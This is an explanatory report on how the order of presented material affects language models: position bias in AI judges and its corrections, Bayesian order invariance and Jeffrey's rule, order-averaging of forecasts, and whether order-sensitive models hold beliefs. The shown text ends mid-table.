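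The October study is good evidence that position bias is now small in several recent judges that explain their verdicts. It does not support skipping the swap test for a judge that replies with a single letter, or for a new kind of material.

### What a flip signals

A judge that flips might be unable to tell which answer is better. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested this with four small open-weight judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The judges flipped on 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs. Sampling does not seem to be the cause, because on 100 of the pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47.

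On the pairs that flipped, the verdict in the original order matched the reference 47% to 51% of the time. The researchers note that arithmetic largely guarantees this, because exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is right, so accuracy over both orders has to be 50%. The more informative figure is for stable pairs, where the verdict matched the reference 60% to 69% of the time. Verdicts that survived a swap were therefore more trustworthy, but 31% to 40% of them were still wrong.

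Shaik and colleagues also predicted flips from a judge's internal state just before its first verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that does not, their predictor rated the first as more likely to flip 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. This could make some second calls unnecessary, but only for someone with access to the model's internals.

Brocai and Becker argue that flips matter less than they seem to. When two texts are almost equal in quality, a well-calibrated judge should give each a near 50% chance of winning. If it samples its verdict from those odds, it will flip on about half of such pairs. These errors do little damage to a ranking of many texts, because the two texts belong close together. Preferring a much worse text is more serious, but such errors are rarer and barely affect the overall flip rate.

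They tested this on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty and 200 student essays with human grades. The table shows results for three of the six judges. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest differences in human rating, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

| Material | Judge | Flips: all pairs | Flips: close | Flips: far | Flips won by first text | Correlation with human ranking |
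|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School texts | GPT-5.4-nano | 22% | 28% | 10% | 61% | 0.69 |
| School texts | GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 34% | 4% | 97% | 0.83 |
| School texts | Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 91% | 54% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Essays | GPT-5.4-nano | 21% | 26% | 15% | 21% | 0.68 |
| Essays | GPT-5.4-mini | 27% | 38% | 16% | 3% | 0.67 |
| Essays | Gemma-3-4B | 66% | 81% | 47% | 100% | 0.67 |

The results support much of the argument. Every judge flipped its verdict more often on close pairs than on far ones. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of the school-text pairs, yet it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which flipped on 22%. Across the 12 combinations of judge and material, consistency on far pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. Overall consistency correlated with it at 0.56, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

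But most of these flips do not look like a calibrated judge's random choices, which would favour the first text about half the time. GPT-5.4-mini's flips went to the first text 97% of the time on school texts and 3% on essays. When the texts were close, their position usually decided the verdict. This does little harm in Brocai and Becker's rankings because they asked about every pair in both orders, so a flip counts as a tie. Someone who asks only once gives nearly all the close calls to one position. The argument is also about rankings, where many comparisons offset each other's errors. It is less reassuring for someone who acts on a single verdict, especially since most of the judges also flipped on 3% to 16% of the far pairs.

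### Rubrics and choosing the best answer

A rubric can make pointwise judging sensitive to order. If the prompt lists a description for each score from 1 to 5, the judge has to choose one, much as in a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges the list in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was the least biased, choosing the first position 20.3% of the time and the last 21.1%.

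The researchers then used the scores to pick the best of four answers. They compared the answer with the highest average score over the ten orders with the answer that won when the judge read the usual order, 1 to 5, ten times. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the winner changed on 21.2% of 80 MT-Bench prompts, 36.2% of 80 Vicuna-Bench prompts, and 38.2% of 400 prompts about news summaries, which covered 100 articles and four criteria. Across all six judges, the figures ranged from 15% to 41%.

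Some of these changes may come from ties. A judge that reads the same order ten times at temperature 0 gives almost the same whole-number score each time, so two answers can easily share the top score. Averaging over different orders produces fractions, which separate them. Xu and colleagues do not say how they broke ties. Ties would help explain why Gemma-3-27B, the most biased judge, had fewer changed winners than GPT-OSS-120B on all three sets. The figures show that the choice of a winner is fragile, but they do not measure position bias alone.

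The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When a model gave separate scores for qualities such as coherence and relevance in response to a single prompt, moving a criterion within the list significantly changed its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest change in an average score was 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Shuffling the score descriptions doesn't address this, because the criteria stay in the same order.

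Pairwise tournaments can also pick a winner by position. Gondara and colleagues ran one that compared every pair of answers once, with the answer listed earlier always shown first. List order was almost unrelated to quality, so with four answers each position should have won about 25% of the time. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the last answer on 44.6% of prompts, and Nemotron chose the first on 67.5%. Practical damage was harder to detect: when the researchers trained small models on answers DeepSeek had selected under different formats, no format was consistently better than another. At the largest selection size, three of four evaluation judges found the models trained on tournament winners significantly better than those trained on randomly chosen answers.

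### Repairs

Telling a judge to ignore the order seems to have little effect. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the bias remained at 99% of its original strength with such an instruction. Lukassen and colleagues gave the instruction to all their judges, and the eight decision models were still biased. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by about a third by adding two worked examples to the prompt, one for each end of the scale.

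Randomizing the order of the answers requires no extra model calls and prevents a model from gaining an advantage by always coming first. It also makes benchmarks fairer. In CALM, a collection of bias tests, the better answer always came first, so Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the pairs they took from it. Otherwise, a judge that picked the first answer every time would have scored 100%. Random order does not remove the bias from any single verdict, though, and it makes real preferences look weaker. In the earlier example with t = 0.4 and b = 1.0, A would win 58% of the time instead of 60%. If b had the size estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, A would win only 50.4% of the time.

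**Swapping the answers and calling disagreements ties** removes verdicts that depend entirely on position, but requires judging each pair twice. It does not remove biases that favor the same answer in both positions, and it may leave few verdicts other than ties. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the news summaries would have been almost all ties. In Soumik's tests on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Swapping combined with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, but that version also changed the prompt, so the gain cannot be credited to the swap alone.

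When a judge reports probabilities, averaging them across the two orders is a finer correction than declaring a tie, because it keeps information that a tie discards. Lukassen and colleagues did this for the decision models, and accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, so asking twice is still cheap.

**An order term in the ranking model.** Cai and colleagues give every answer a score and every judge its own b, and estimate them all together. This can work even if the judge sees each pair in only one order. Suppose three answers have scores X, Y and Z. The judge sees the first answer before the second, the second before the third, and the third before the first. The log-odds that the answer shown first wins add up to

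(X − Y + b) + (Y − Z + b) + (Z − X + b) = 3b

The scores cancel, leaving only the position bias. The method removes a constant bias but not one that varies with the material. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text when judging school texts and the second when judging essays, so a correction estimated on one would increase the bias on the other. The corrected ranking still reflects the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's, so Cai and colleagues add human comparisons.

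Developers can train a judge to give the same verdict in both orders, which should reduce flips on pairs like those in the training data. But consistency alone does not favour the right verdict. Ok and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions that reducing flips can also make wrong answers more stable. The decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B suggest that later training may also bring the bias back.

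A jury takes a majority vote over several verdicts. Having the same judge vote five times on the same order reduces noise but strengthens position bias. In the example with t = 0.4 and b = 1.0, a single vote would pick A 80% of the time when A comes first and 35% when it comes second. With a majority of five, those figures would be 94% and 24%. In practice, votes from one judge are so similar that extra votes have little effect. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of votes from Qwen3-1.7B from one to five, accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

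Combining different judges might cancel out their position biases, but only if some favor the first answer and others the second. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a jury of judges with different biases achieves this, but they estimated that GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all favored the second answer, though DeepSeek's bias was close to zero. Showing jury members the answers in different orders is safer, because it doesn't depend on which position each judge favors.

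### Consistency and validity

Suppose a judge passes the swap test on every pair. Someone might reason as follows:

1. The judge gives the same verdict in both orders.
2. Therefore, the position of the answers does not decide its verdict.
3. Therefore, its verdict reflects which answer is better.

The second statement follows from the first, but the third does not follow from the second. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in either order and on every repeat. If the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, the judge is right no more often than a coin toss. In the log-odds model, b is zero for this judge and t depends only on length. Testing both orders recovers t exactly, but t measures whatever in the answers affects the judge, which need not be quality.

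Real judges have milder preferences of this kind. Soumik showed five judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose. The score was 0.10 for GPT-4o and between 0.40 and 0.76 for the other four judges, far larger than any of the position scores. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

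Length can count for or against an answer. Soumik had answers expanded to about 2.8 times their length and found that three judges preferred the longer version, one preferred the shorter and one was nearly neutral. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, all five judges from 2026 ruled against the better answer too often when it contained padding. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict across 21 judges, but they used answers as models had written them, so answers of different lengths may also have differed in other ways. The other two studies changed the length deliberately. A swap test would detect none of these preferences, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length or style.

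Norman and colleagues used about 541,000 judgments to test a related inference, that repeatable verdicts are valid. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, with a reliability above 0.95, but had position biases of 0.192 and 0.125. If there were no ties, swapping the answers must have changed their verdicts on at least 38% and 25% of pairs. The researchers call this combination a paradox, but they also explain that a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time it sees the answers in the same order.

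Their results also show that a judge can have little position bias and still agree poorly with people. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of 0.013 but the lowest kappa of the 21 judges, 0.376. DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-largest position bias, 0.094, and the third-highest kappa, 0.486. Anyone choosing between the two by position bias alone would have picked the one that agreed less with people. GPT-5.4-mini may also be less consistent than it looks, because this measure of position bias can miss flips in opposite directions.

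Agreement with people is easy to overstate. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance, but chance would have to produce 69% agreement to explain this one if both figures covered the same comparisons. The 84.9% excludes comparisons that people called ties, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Agreement on one task may also not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

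Testing validity requires pairs for which the tester knows the better answer. Some pairs should also include a feature that might sway the judge against that answer. Lukassen and colleagues did this by adding an invented citation to one answer in each pair. A typical decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time without the citation, 81% with it on the worse answer, and 41% with it on the better one. A test that added citations only to worse answers would have overstated the judge's accuracy, because the judge tended to avoid the answer with the citation.

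## Whether models weigh evidence the same way in any order

The tests so far have counted changed answers, but a model's probability can change a lot while its answer stays the same. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that a drug works when a favourable trial comes first and a 60% chance when it comes last. It would answer "yes" both times, so a flip rate would not count the change. But someone deciding whether to pay for another trial might act differently on the two estimates. The change is a mistake only if the order of evidence should not affect the probability.

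### Why Bayesian updating ignores order

Bayesian updating multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false)

Take even odds, 1 to 1, and two pieces of evidence with ratios of 4 and 1/2.

1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2

1 × 1/2 × 4 = 2

The odds end at 2 to 1 in either order, which is a probability of 67%. Only the intermediate probability differs, at 80% in one order and 33% in the other.

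The result also holds when pieces of evidence overlap. If two newspapers print the same agency report and the report has a ratio of 4, the first paper someone reads has a ratio of 4 and the second has a ratio of 1 because it adds nothing, so the product is 4 in either order. In general, each ratio must account for the evidence already seen. The product is then the ratio for all the evidence together, which doesn't depend on the order.

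All this assumes that the order is not itself evidence. If a company always puts its best trial at the top of a report, readers can learn something about a trial from its position.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Observations are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable:

P(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = the same probability for any rearrangement of z₁ to zₙ

If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at the start, a Bayesian who has seen h heads in n tosses gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. The sequence heads, heads, tails then has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads has the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Forecasts like these are called exchangeable, because reordering the observations does not change the probability of the sequence. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti links exchangeability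 to Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) explain in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that, under mild conditions, forecasts are exchangeable exactly when they match those of a Bayesian who treats the observations as independent draws from a process with unknown settings.

A forecaster has the martingale property when its current credence equals the average credence it expects to have later. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, should be more confident already. Before the first toss, for example, the Bayesian's credence in heads is 1/2. Afterwards it will be 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, which averages to 1/2.

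Exchangeability implies the martingale property, because if swapping the next toss with the tenth changes no probabilities, heads must now be equally probable on both. The converse is false. Suppose a forecaster counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, and moves her credence a fifth of the way towards each result. She has the martingale property, since from a credence p her expected next credence is 0.8p + 0.2p = p. But starting from 0.5, heads then tails takes her to 0.6 and then 0.48, while tails then heads takes her to 0.4 and then 0.52, because she gives the latest result too much weight. A forecaster who passes a martingale test can therefore still be sensitive to order, though failing one does show that her forecasts aren't exchangeable.

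### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Seeing a coin land heads settles the matter, but many observations only make something more probable. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for these, which Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, states as follows. Suppose an observation changes the probabilities of some exclusive possibilities, E₁ to Eₙ, to e₁ to eₙ, and changes no probability conditional on any of them. The new probability of any event A is then

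q(A) = e₁ × p(A | E₁) + … + eₙ × p(A | Eₙ)

Under this rule, order can matter. Wagner's numerical example is easier to follow as a story about a witness who glimpses a vehicle at dusk. These are the witness's probabilities beforehand:

| | Dark | Pale |
|---|---|---|
| Van | 10% | 20% |
| Car | 40% | 30% |

After looking at the outline, the witness is 50% confident that the vehicle was a van, and after looking at the colour, 50% confident that it was dark.

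- **Outline, then colour:** "van" rises from 30% to 50%. Most vans are pale, so "dark" falls from 50% to 45.2%. The colour then puts "dark" back at 50%, which lowers "van" to 48.9%.
- **Colour, then outline:** "dark" is already at 50%, so the colour changes nothing. The outline raises "van" to 50% and lowers "dark" to 45.2%.

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved that the two orders agree if and only if neither update changes the probabilities that the other one sets. Here, updating on the outline changed the probabilities for the colour, so the two orders disagree.

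Some philosophers regard this as a defect, because the witness seems to learn the same two things in either order. Wagner agrees that identical learning should lead to identical conclusions, but rejects the objection's other assumption, that identical learning means arriving at the same new probabilities. A probability of 50% for "dark" reflects everything the witness knows, including what the outline suggested, so it doesn't measure what the colour alone contributed.

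In 1978 Hartry Field identified a better measure, the ratio of the new odds to the old. In the outline-first story, the outline moved the odds on a van from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3. The colour moved the odds on "dark" from 19:23 to 1:1, a factor of 23/19. A witness who saw the colour first and learned exactly this much from it would have gone from 50% to 54.8% on "dark". Applying the outline's factor of 7/3 then gives 48.9% for "van" and 50% for "dark", as before. The ratio has to use odds. Jeffrey tried the ratio of new to old probabilities, but Wagner shows that the reversed sequence then passes through a stage where the probabilities add up to 441/437, which is more than 1.

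Daniel Garber objected that if each glimpse had a fixed effect, the witness would approach certainty just by looking at the same thing repeatedly. Wagner replied that Field's mathematics works without that assumption. The factor measures what someone learns from a glimpse, and they may learn nothing from a tenth identical one.

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends Jeffrey's rule by considering the experiences that produce the numbers. A witness whose confidence rises from 45.2% to 50% on seeing the colour has had a different experience from one whose confidence stays at 50%. Reversing the numbers therefore does not reverse the experiences, so the comparison does not show a fault in the rule. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, thinks this fails as a general defence. She argues that if Lange is right,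 the rule takes the wrong kind of input, which would also be a defect.

Both sides agree that the same information should lead to the same conclusion. Order-dependence is irrational when both orders convey the same information and the order itself conveys none. Ten findings written out in a prompt usually meet these conditions, since each finding reads the same wherever it appears. A prompt that tells a model "you are now 50% confident that it was a van" does not, because that is the kind of input that made the witness's conclusions depend on order.

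### The martingale test

Falck and colleagues introduced the martingale property as a test of language models and reported the first violations. They motivate the test with the example of a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. If the model's forecast for patient 100 differs on average from its forecast for patient 51, the company's decision may depend on the order in which the model fills in the patients, even though that order is arbitrary.

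The researchers gave a model a list of observations and had it continue the list many times. If the martingale property holds, later items in these continuations should have the same average as earlier ones. To estimate how much difference to expect from chance, the researchers sampled a standard Bayesian model in the same way.

After 50 simulated coin tosses, most of the models stayed within that range when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more common when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, GPT-3.5 passed in the main setting but deviated in others, while Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of GPT-3 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

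These results show that the models were not exact Bayesian forecasters of exchangeable data. They are weaker evidence about order-sensitivity in reading, because nobody rearranged any evidence. A long continuation also gives a model many chances to depart from Bayesian behaviour. Falck and colleagues point out that if it does so with probability p at each step, it does so at least once in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, which is 63% for p = 1% and 100 steps. A model could drift in this way and still weigh a fixed list of findings quite well. All the models tested are also several generations old.

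### What order-dependence costs

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much this worsens the models' predictions. They measure this by log loss. A forecaster who gives probability p to what happens loses −ln p, in units called nats. The excess loss is how much more a forecaster loses on average than an ideal one.

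For evidence whose order carries no information, they prove that

average excess loss of single orderings = excess loss of the order-averaged prediction + J

J is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. It is the extra log loss, on average, from using one randomly chosen ordering instead of averaging the predictions from all of them.

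Suppose the ideal probability of "yes" is 0.7, and a model gives 0.8 under one ordering of the evidence and 0.6 under the other. Averaging the two predictions gives exactly 0.7, the ideal value.

| Prediction | Loss if yes | Loss if no | Average loss when "yes" is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.639 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 (average) | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |

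The average loss is 0.636 nats for single orderings and 0.611 nats for the averaged prediction, so J is about 0.025 nats. This is small for a difference of 20 percentage points between orderings. A larger difference adds much more loss. By a corollary of the theorem, a model that gives 0.9 under half of the orderings and 0.1 under the rest must have an average excess loss of at least 0.16 nats, whatever the ideal is.

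Chlon and colleagues measured excess loss directly with random sequences of symbols, for which they could calculate the Bayesian forecast. After 256 symbols, Qwen2.5-7B had an excess loss of 0.020 bits when there were two possible symbols and 0.039 bits when there were four. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. But 256 symbols make an easy test, because by then predicting from past frequencies gives nearly the same forecast as the Bayesian calculation. When Qwen2.5-7B had seen only four symbols, with four possible, its forecast, averaged over orderings of those symbols, was 0.116 bits from the Bayesian one, though much closer to it than to the past frequencies.

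The benefit of averaging predictions over different orders varied widely on practical tasks. For 1,200 MMLU questions, shuffling the eight worked examples in the prompt and averaging over 16 orders reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.0023 nats, with no clear change in accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the evidence passages for 3,059 factual questions, averaging reduced loss by 0.104 nats per token for the same model and 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B. The reduction for Qwen is about four times the J in the worked example, so the effect of order is not small for every model. These tasks have no known Bayesian answer to compare with, so the reductions measure how much averaging helped, but not how good the averaged predictions were.

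The theorem holds for any forecaster, including one who guesses at random, so it gives no reason to think that a model's average is close to the ideal. A model that answers 0.2 under every ordering when the ideal is 0.7 has a J of zero and an excess loss of 0.58 nats. The theorem is also about averages, and a small average loss doesn't guarantee that different orderings lead to the same decision. Someone who will approve a drug only when the probability is above 0.75 would approve it at 0.8 and reject it at 0.6.

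Averaging over orders can do harm when the order matters. Chlon and colleagues changed how Qwen2.5-7B numbers the positions of worked examples, so that each example starts from the same number. On the symbol-prediction task, this cut the variation between orderings by a factor of 21 and raised the loss by only 0.020 nats. On a task where the first example had a special meaning, it raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660.

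### Moving a finding within the evidence

A more direct test presents the same evidence in different orders and records the model's probability each time. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) did this with published results from biology. A model might have to judge the claim that a particular drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells, given experiments on related drugs, genes and cells. It then stated the probability that a further experiment it had not been shown would support the claim.

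For each claim, the researchers placed one strong supporting finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten findings. The other nine were neutral and stayed in the same order. The researchers used 256 claims from each of three areas: drug effects, gene knockouts and genetic associations. The table compares the probability when the strong finding came first with the average for the three later positions, in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of odds). Ibis0 is their name for versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they trained on this task.

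| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | 95% interval | A later 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
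| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

These average effects are small, and GPT-5.6-Sol shows no clear effect. Reasoning before answering lowered the figure by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. This brought Qwen3 closer to zero, but it changed Ibis0's slight bias toward the first position into a slight bias toward later ones. The classifier, which outputs a number without writing any text, made the most accurate forecasts and also had the largest position effect, so a model can forecast accurately and still be sensitive to order.

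An average can also hide shifts in opposite directions, as position bias scores do for judges. With 768 claims, the width of GPT-5.6-Sol's interval implies that the shifts on individual claims had a standard deviation of nearly 4 decibans, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 70%. For Claude Opus 5 it was about 1.4 decibans, enough to move 50% to 58%. Part of this spread is probably chance variation between runs, and a few extreme cases could account for much of it. Still, the near-zero average for GPT-5.6-Sol shows only that it doesn't systematically favour the first position. The test also moved one strong finding among neutral ones, which may be easier for models to handle than a reordering of several strong findings that conflict.

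Igoe and colleagues tested conflicting evidence separately by pairing a supporting finding with an invented one of equal size in the opposite direction and averaging over both orders. In Bayesian updating, if neither finding changes the weight of the other, the effect of the pair in decibans should equal the sum of the separate effects. The measured effect differed from that sum by 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-Sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5, and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. On this material, Claude Opus 5 departed further from Bayesian updating in how it combined evidence than in its average response to position.

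An earlier study found that order still made a difference after a model had received all the evidence. In *Elicitation Matters* (May 2026), Lei and Cooper asked a language model to estimate an unknown curve from 20 points, revealed one at a time. Each run presented the same 20 points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order. They did 60 runs with each order, covering six types of curve. After every new point, the model predicted the height of the curve at 41 places, and they calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answers.

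As a control, they gave the same sequences to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that fits a curve and estimates the uncertainty everywhere along it. With its settings fixed, a Gaussian process follows Bayes' rule exactly, so it reached the same final state in every order, while the language model's final state depended on the order. The Gaussian process's uncertainty only shrank as points accumulated, but the language model's confidence fell and then recovered, reaching its low point earlier when the most informative points came first.

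Lei and Cooper do not quantify the difference in the final state, so their result is better evidence that the difference exists than of how large it is. They also asked for immediate answers without written reasoning, whereas Igoe and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort. That may be one reason the later study found such small average effects. A model's confidence in the digits it writes is also not quite the same as its confidence in a curve.

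### Using a probability from one ordering

A probability from one random ordering is a sample from the probabilities the model would give across all orderings. One such sample per question is enough to measure how well a model forecasts in ordinary use. A tester who scores a thousand questions, each in one random order, gets a fair estimate of the loss, including J, that users will see when they also rely on a single ordering.

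For a single decision, the model's probability has to be far enough from the decision threshold that reordering the evidence would not change the choice. If someone will act above 50% and reordering typically moves the probability by 6 points, a stated 90% is safe, but a stated 53% could fall below the threshold in another order. Running the model on a few more orderings will show how much its probability varies, and averaging the results reduces that variation.

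The number needs more caution when it feeds into a further calculation. The 80% and 60% from the drug example correspond to odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Updating on the next trial multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio, so the final odds will still differ by a factor of about 2.7, however strong the new evidence is.

Averaging over orderings removes only J, and in the biology study most of the error came from other sources. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not score significantly better than a forecaster who always says 50%, and both changed their probabilities by more than the evidence justified. But given one true claim and one false one, they assigned the higher probability to the true claim about three quarters of the time. A scientist could reasonably use such probabilities to decide which claim to test first, but not to estimate how likely a claim is to be true.

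## Whether a model whose answers change with order has beliefs

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and concludes that the patient has kidney disease, then concludes the opposite when the same facts come in a different order. A sceptic might argue that the model has no belief about the patient at all:

1. Anyone who believes a claim treats it the same way in every equivalent presentation.
2. The model's answers about the claim change with an order that should not matter.
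3. Therefore, the model has no belief about the claim.

If the argument requires believers to treat a claim in exactly the same way every time, it is valid, but it also implies that people lack many of the beliefs they seem to have. It is more plausible to require that believers treat a claim in mostly the same way. But then a single changed answer doesn't establish the conclusion, and the sceptic has to show how often the answers change and why. The argument also applies to only one claim at a time. Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on about 13% of items across six orderings, so even the strict version doesn't rule out beliefs about most of the items.

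### What belief requires

On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to speak and act in certain ways. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) use a version from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms it when asked directly. This account gives the most support to sceptics about model beliefs, since a model that says yes in one order and no in the other does not consistently affirm the claim. But consistency comes in degrees, and Ward and colleagues score it. For example, they count a model as coherent if it agrees that birds have wings, that a blackbird is a bird, and that blackbirds have wings. They conclude that models can have consistent beliefs on the questions tested, but warn that this may not hold in other contexts.

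Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough, a definition quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this account, order-sensitivity counts against belief only to the extent that it makes the belief a poor predictor of the model's answers. For example, "it believes the claim" predicts the answers well if the model affirms the claim under 95% of orderings, but a rule about positions predicts them better if the model picks whichever option comes first.

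In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give a representational account of belief. They ask whether a model has an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine its output. They require this representation to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Under the coherence requirement, a measurement of belief should give the same result for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as for the same two statements in reverse order. However, they don't expect any system to meet this requirement perfectly, and they point out that people don't either.

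Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence isn't enough for belief, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. An incoherent reading may also come from a flaw in the probe, a small program trained to read truth values from a model's internal states. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes in earlier work, adding negated sentences to one set of common facts lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Differences between internal states are also weak evidence of different beliefs, since a model can represent two orderings differently and still reach the same answer.

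### Incoherent beliefs or no beliefs

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call a toaster arational because norms of rationality do not apply to it. They do apply to a person, so a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. The sceptic takes a model's incoherence as a sign that it is arational like the toaster, but the model could instead have beliefs and be irrational.

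Hofweber and colleagues think that whether a language model has beliefs depends on how it was trained. On their view, a belief is defective if it is false, but imagining something false is not a mistake. If developers train a model only to predict text, its internal states succeed when they predict the text, including any falsehoods and contradictions. Those states are therefore not beliefs, and no norm requires them to cohere. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of what the states are for, and then the norms apply. The researchers acknowledge the difficulty that human raters can reward only what they take to be true.

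On this view, it can be a failure of rationality when a chatbot's answer changes with order, although the cause may be hard to establish because the chatbot also learned from incoherent text. Training on contradictory text could lead a model to affirm both a claim and its denial, but it is less clear why it would lead a model to favour whichever option comes first.

### Whether an answer measures a credence

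Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's credence in a claim p. They take the probabilities of its possible replies to "Is it the case that p?" and compute

credence in p = probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

If "yes", "indeed" and similar replies have a total probability of 0.56, denials have 0.24, and all other replies have 0.20, the credence is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24), or 70%.

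In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) doubt that such numbers track credences, even if models have them. They object that a formula of this kind ignores replies such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the claim. They add that the probability of "yes" varies between wordings that mean the same thing, so the formula has to favour one wording arbitrarily. A formula based on one ordering favours that ordering just as arbitrarily.

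Other measurements also have problems. When a model states its confidence in words, the answer is one sample from the many it might have given. A tester could instead ask a yes-or-no question 100 times and count the answers, but the count depends on the temperature. A model that says yes 70% of the time at temperature 1 would say it about 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% at 2. Keeling and Street think a temperature of 1 is defensible because it is the usual setting in training, but they see no established reason why the count should match a credence.

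These doubts also weaken the sceptic's argument. If answers are a poor measure of belief, neither a changed answer nor a stable one is good evidence of whether the model holds the belief.

### Four causes of a changed answer

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question can change with the order of the options for at least four reasons. Running both orders many times helps distinguish these reasons, but doing so usually requires some other test too.

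| Cause | Many runs in both orders | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Neither answer leads after correction for position | Answers to related questions do not fit together |
| Near-indifference | Neither answer leads after correction for position | Slightly stronger evidence for one side settles the answer in both orders |
| Stable opinion, badly elicited | One answer leads after correction for position | Another format gives that answer in both orders |
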